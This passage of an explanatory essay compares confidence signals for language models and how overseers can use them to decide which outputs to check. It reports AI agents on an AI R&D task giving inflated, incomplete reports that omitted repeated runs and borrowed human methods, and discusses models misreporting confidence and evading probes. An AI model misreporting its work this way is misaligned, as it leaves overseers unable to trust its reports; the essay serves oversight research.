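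After training, Qwen3.5 9B's predictions matched its accuracy almost perfectly in arithmetic (a correlation of 0.99), where the test questions closely resembled the training ones. On new medical topics, they followed how concentrated its answer probabilities were (0.94) more closely than its accuracy (0.81). A model that puts 97% of its probability on one wrong option has high concentration but near-zero accuracy on that question, and in such cases the trained model wrongly predicted success. The predictions began to follow concentration early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. They followed accuracy only later, and only on questions close to the training data.

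The part of trained confidence that generalises is a limited kind of self-knowledge, since it concerns the distribution of the model's own answers. Like agreement between sampled answers, it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Detecting those errors seems to require training on similar questions, which is closer to learning which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

Some of that map may describe language models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, without training them to judge, whether they could answer questions. On factual tests, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said "yes". When one model said "yes" and another said "no", the first was no more likely to do better once the researchers accounted for overall differences in ability. The models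 gave only yes-or-no judgements, which may hide finer differences.

However, the confidence ratings of a model trained with RLCR depend on the particular solution as well as the question. Damani and colleagues found that confidence varied more across different attempts at one question than across repeated ratings of one attempt. Weighting each attempt's vote by its confidence also gave more accurate answers than a plain majority vote, which suggests that better attempts tended to get higher ratings. The model doesn't need private knowledge to rate attempts this way, because another reader might spot the same weaknesses in a written solution.

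The skill also transfers unevenly. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), training on HotpotQA improved confidence on medical cases, but training on medical cases didn't help on HotpotQA. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports no stable benefit from moving trained probes between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Confidence training does not always carry over from one form of question to another. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned to rate their confidence in single questions but got no better at choosing which of two questions they were surer about. Training on the comparison task did not improve the single-question ratings either. A model that had simply gained access to how sure it was should be able to do both. Training on both tasks together improved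 results on unfamiliar data, raising AUROC by 0.03 and lowering ECE by 0.04 compared with training on one.

### Answers that nobody can check

A scoring rule can only be applied when there is an outcome to score against. Trivia and mathematics have answer keys, and forecasts come true or not, but there is no key for a research plan or a piece of advice. Developers can have a person or another model grade such work, but the model then scores best by stating the chance that the grader will approve. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The grader will approve 70% of the time, so the model gets the best expected score by stating 70%.

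*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to be consistent across related questions, which often needs no answer key. It proposes keeping the ordinary training objective too, because a model can be consistent in trivial ways, such as giving everyone the same reply. It also cites an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with the user.

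When an imperfect grader marks the answers, repeated training may make convincing errors more common, because it favours whatever the grader accepts. Stated confidence would then rise with those errors, even under a proper scoring rule. With a reliable answer key, further training should move stated confidence towards the true chance of being correct, at least on the kinds of question in the training data. This is an advantage over rewarding models for sounding cautious, since a model can learn to sound cautious about everything.

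A trained confidence signal can also become outdated as the model changes. Fu and colleagues had to retrain their model's judgement after teaching it new facts. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a separate confidence estimator that kept an AUROC of at least 0.869 when the researchers applied it to other stages of a model's training. When they applied it to a model undergoing RLCR, it helped early on but became less consistent later.

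Some of this damage can be repaired with little data. Xiao and colleagues moved a trained correctness predictor to a new dataset, where it ranked answers better than a predictor trained on that dataset. Its calibration was worse at first, but adjusting its scores with 5% of the new data eliminated the difference. The same adjustment should correct a signal that drifts over time, provided that the signal still ranks right answers above wrong ones and someone can check a small sample of answers.

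## Which kind of confidence should overseers rely on?

Overseers are the people or systems that decide whether to accept, check or reject a model's outputs. They rarely have time to check everything, so they need a signal to help them choose what to check. When the number of checks is fixed, the signal only needs to rank outputs well by how likely they are to be wrong. System B is overconfident, but it ranks its outputs better than System A does, so 40 checks catch 27 of the 30 errors with System B and only about 12 with System A.

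Calibration matters when the overseer can choose how many answers to check, because they then have to weigh the chance of an error against the effort of looking for it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Ramsey's traveller faced the same choice when deciding how far to walk to ask for directions, so the same formula applies. Suppose a check always reveals an error, and let c be the burden of a check and L the harm from an undetected error, measured in the same units. The overseer should check whenever the chance that the answer is right is below 1 − c/L. This threshold is 80% if the harm is 5 times the burden, and 98% if it is 50 times the burden.

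The table shows the total loss from 100 answers for an overseer who follows this rule, counting each check as 1. In the last column, the overseer uses System B's record to read "99%" as 95% and "90%" as 32.5%.

| Cost of a missed error | System A | System B, as stated | System B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 46 |
| 5 | 100 | 150 | 55 |
| 50 | 100 | 190 | 100 |

At the two higher costs of a missed error, an overseer who believes System B's numbers does worse than one who uses System A, because "99%" and "90%" lead them to skip checks they should make. Correcting the numbers makes System B at least as good as System A in every row. When a missed error costs 50, the overseer should check everything, so System B's better ranking saves no money.

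In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of reasoning into a measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score. The user either accepts an answer or goes without one. Accepting a right answer scores 1, going without scores 0, and accepting a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t), the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Accepting is better on average than going without when the chance of being right is above t. For someone who loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, t is 0.9.

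The score averages over every value of t from 0 to 1. A user accepts an answer with stated confidence s whenever t is no higher than s, so a right answer scores s. A wrong answer incurs penalties over the same range, which add up to a score of s + ln(1 − s). This is −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. On average, System A scores 0.34, while System B scores 0.19 with its stated confidence and 0.50 with its corrected confidence.

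Wu and colleagues scored the stated confidence of 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All 12 scored above zero on medical exam questions and below zero on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. A user who ignored every answer would score zero, so on SimpleQA this would have been better than using the models' confidence to decide which answers to accept. Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss large differences in these scores. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE on SimpleQA, 68% and 69%, but scored −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

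The researchers then corrected five models' ratings using a separate set of answers they had already marked. Llama's score rose from −2.97 to 0.02. But Llama got 19.4% of the questions right, and a model that wrote "19.4%" beside every answer would also score 0.02. The other four models' scores also ended up close to what a constant rating would give them. The correction stopped the ratings from doing harm, but it left the overseer with something very like System A.

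An overseer who knows how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer doesn't need the average over all thresholds. Half the weight in that average goes to users who would accept an answer more likely to be wrong than right, and few people who oversee medical or legal work would do that. Wu and colleagues' method allows other weightings, the simplest of which is to use only the threshold that applies to the overseer.

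### The case for each signal

Answer probability takes almost no extra compute, because the model calculates it anyway. It has a fine scale, and the overseer doesn't have to ask the model to rate its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues grouped Gemma 3 27B's answers to four-option questions by confidence and found that error rates fell almost in a straight line as confidence rose (a correlation of −0.97 across the groups). Answer probability suits short answers with fixed options, where changes to the prompt affect it least.

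Many companies hide their models' token probabilities. *UtilityBench* (2026), which compares confidence signals when some errors matter more than others, had to use stated confidence for the models it reached through companies' servers. On models that the researchers ran themselves, asking for a confidence rating also made the token probabilities more useful. An overseer who can see those probabilities may therefore benefit from asking for a rating, even if they ignore the rating itself.

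Sampling agreement requires only the ability to ask the model the same question again. It is good at exposing invented details, which tend to change between replies, as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday did. But it multiplies the computation needed for every answer, and it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Probes can detect information about accuracy that a model doesn't state in its output. Once trained, a probe takes very little extra computation, because it uses activations the model already produces. The overseer needs access to those activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong, and has to retrain the probe when the task or the model changes. A probe may have learned to predict something other than correctness, such as whether the model will keep its answer.

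Stated confidence is the only internal signal that every model can supply for a few extra tokens. It can also take account of a long argument in a way that the probability of the final answer can't. In every UtilityBench comparison, it ranked answers better than the model's bare decision to answer or decline. Asking for it differently can help a great deal. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and took the most probable, all five models they tested scored better than with a single rating. Llama's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, without using any answers marked right or wrong. Its ranking of right and wrong answers hardly changed, so most of the gain came from stating lower confidence.

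Overseers have two reasons to be cautious about a model's stated confidence. First, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* suggests that a high rating may partly mean that the model will stand by its answer. Second, a model whose ratings are always high can appear to follow an overseer's instructions while ignoring them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared models' decisions to answer with their stated confidence and the threshold they had been given. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 were highly consistent, but only because their confidence was almost always above the threshold and they almost always answered.

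In an outside check, the overseer runs the code, looks up the source, repeats the calculation or asks an expert, without relying on the model's confidence. This adds evidence about the answer itself, whereas the other four signals describe the model. Some checks take seconds, such as running a computer proof through a proof checker, and others take weeks, such as repeating an experiment. A check can also test the wrong thing, so code can pass its tests and still be wrong. A second language model is a weaker check than it seems, because models often get the same questions wrong.

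Overseers must also consider whether a model has reason to misreport, for instance because its training rewarded it for getting work accepted. Stated confidence offers no protection, because the model can write any number. Agreement and answer probability offer little more, because a model that has settled on a false answer in its reasoning can repeat it in every sample and write it with a probability close to 1. A probe's readings should be harder to fake, because a model has less control over its activations than over its words. But researchers have mostly trained correctness probes on ordinary mistakes, not deliberate ones. And if developers used a probe's readings as a reward, training could change the readings without improving the answers.

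| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Long reasoning and agent work | If the model has reason to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Weak, often close to 1 by the time the model answers | Weak |
| Sampling agreement | Text | Several more runs | Expensive, and long outputs are hard to compare | Weak |
| Probe | Activations | Marked answers, then very little | Uncertain, since the information may be spread over many positions | Possibly better, but unproven |
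| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | Easy to get, but often high on failures | None |
| Outside check | The output, and often a record of the work | Seconds to weeks | Strong, if it covers the claims that matter | Strong, if the model can't influence the check |

### What people do with a confidence signal

A good signal can still fail if the person who sees it misreads it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence reaches its users. People read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the readers couldn't see.

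| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' explanations therefore conveyed very little of the information in the probabilities. The gap may be smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which makes the probabilities more informative. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

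Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording, so that some explanations began with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure". In the cases they selected because the wording happened to match the model's probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing which answers to doubt is of little use to overseers who can't find better ones, and these people didn't know the subjects well. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

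Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether people recover from an AI's errors. They gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each. Four groups saw an AI's answers, which were wrong on four puzzles, and a fifth group worked alone. People who also saw the AI's probabilities solved 37.5% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. With 20 people in each group, the differences in recovery were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and neither were the differences in accuracy between the groups with AI help.

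The order reversed when another 80 people answered logic questions from the law school admission test. Written explanations gave the best recovery, at 47.5%, compared with 35.0% for probabilities, though people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Explanations also raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 47.0% for probabilities. The paper gives the same test statistics for recovery and accuracy in this experiment. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the recovery result is less certain than it appears. Written explanations may help more on these questions because readers can check the logic, which makes an explanation partly an outside check.

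Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate a fixed rule would have been on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This calculation used existing responses, so the rule needs a test with new people. If the result holds, overseers should use the AI's confidence to decide who handles a case, as well as displaying it beside the answer.

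Simple confidence labels have small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned without regard to whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and that of answers marked low confidence at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount.

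The type of indicator no longer affected trust once people learned whether the answer was right. On average, trust then rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues report that it fell more when the wrong answer had been marked as high-confidence, and suggest that developers prefer cautious indicators. But people who start with more trust can lose more of it, so a larger fall doesn't prove that they ended up trusting the chatbot less. Deliberately low numbers would also lead an overseer to make checks that aren't worth the effort.

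The eight users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One said that high confidence meant the AI had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. She would let a high rating replace an outside check, when it should help users decide what to check.

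Fluent advice can also raise people's own confidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI said "I don't know" to 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for its advice said it to 3%. In another, access to AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 while their share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

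Financial incentives made people with AI access only a little more likely to say "I don't know". When they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, they said it 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI said it 41% of the time. The results were similar when people saw the advice without asking for it.

The researchers argue that delegating to the tool wasn't sensible, because it was unreliable. But the participants had to judge it by their past experience, and AI models are right about most things people ask them. The experiment shows what happens when a model fails on an unusual kind of question and nothing warns the user, but not how often AI advice makes people worse off. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people were slightly more confident in their own decisions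 when an AI's certainty was high.

Some experiments have found clearer benefits from showing confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw an AI's confidence levels came to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found a trade-off instead. Helping people judge an overconfident AI made them misuse its advice less often, but they failed to use good advice 80% of the time, up from 73%, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

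Making answers easy to check may work better than adding a warning. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people received false health information from a chatbot. A small icon warning of possible errors didn't reduce their trust. Nearly half of those offered a button to verify the answer clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did. People who choose to verify may already be more sceptical, so the button probably caused only part of the drop.

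### Agents that report on their own work

When an agent carries out a long task alone, the overseer often sees little more than its final report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) shows why such a report is a poor basis for trust. Owen and Bye's organisation, Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

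Both agents reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Both agents noted in their transcripts that this would falsely raise their scores, but Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

A confidence rating would not have solved this problem, because a model can be justifiably confident in every sentence of a misleading report. The reports said nothing directly untrue about the methods, but they omitted that the methods did little or that other people had invented them. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on the human one and searched the code for the human method's name, but didn't mention that method in its report. These omissions showed up in the record of what the agents did,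 so an overseer should have such a record and make sure the agent can't edit it.

This was a single task with a few agents, so it can't show how often agents overstate their results. But it fits the findings of *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which tested confidence signals on agents. Both stated confidence and a signal based on sampling were close to their maximum on tasks the agents had failed. Newer models still need checking. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two leaders on Epoch's overall index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

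The internal signals are also less informative on long tasks because small chances of error compound. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, and one uncorrected error spoils the result, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An agent can therefore be highly confident at every step and still fail often. Measuring agreement between repeated attempts at the whole task would avoid this problem, but five attempts at Epoch's task would have taken 15,000 hours of computing for each model.

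### Matching the signal to the task

For classification and other short answers with fixed options, an overseer who can see the token probabilities should start with answer probability. It takes almost no extra computation, and its scale is fine enough that the overseer can set a threshold anywhere.

For short factual questions to a commercial model, stated confidence is the natural starting point. The overseer should ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and keep the wording of the request fixed, because ratings change with the wording. As with eyewitnesses, the overseer should record the rating before anyone reacts to the answer. A few extra samples are worth taking when invented details are the main danger.

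A probe makes sense for developers who have access to the model's activations and a large volume of similar work. They should first test whether the probe beats a simple predictor that sees only the question. If it doesn't, the simple predictor will work at least as well without access to the model.

When a model does long reasoning or agent work, or has an incentive to misreport, overseers should use outside checks to decide what to accept, and use the model's confidence only to help order those checks. Where tests or proof checkers take little time and compute to run, there is little point in consulting the model's confidence first.

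Any of these choices could be wrong for a particular task, so the overseer should test the signal on a random sample of real outputs from that task before relying on it. The overseer should check every output in the sample, then measure how well the signal ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones and how often outputs are wrong at each confidence level. A threshold set on easy questions will let through too many errors on hard ones, where Michael and colleagues found models most overconfident. Wu and colleagues found that a fairly small sample was enough for most of the improvement in calibration, at least for one model.

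Overseers need a larger sample of checked answers when missed errors do more harm. Suppose a check costs $1 and a missed error costs $100. The overseer should then skip the check only if fewer than 1% of answers at a given confidence level are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors 37% of the time, so a sample without errors is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%. It takes about 300 checked answers without an error to reduce that chance to 5%. The overseer should also keep checking a random sample of the answers they would otherwise accept, because a record of only the doubtful cases will never include confident errors.
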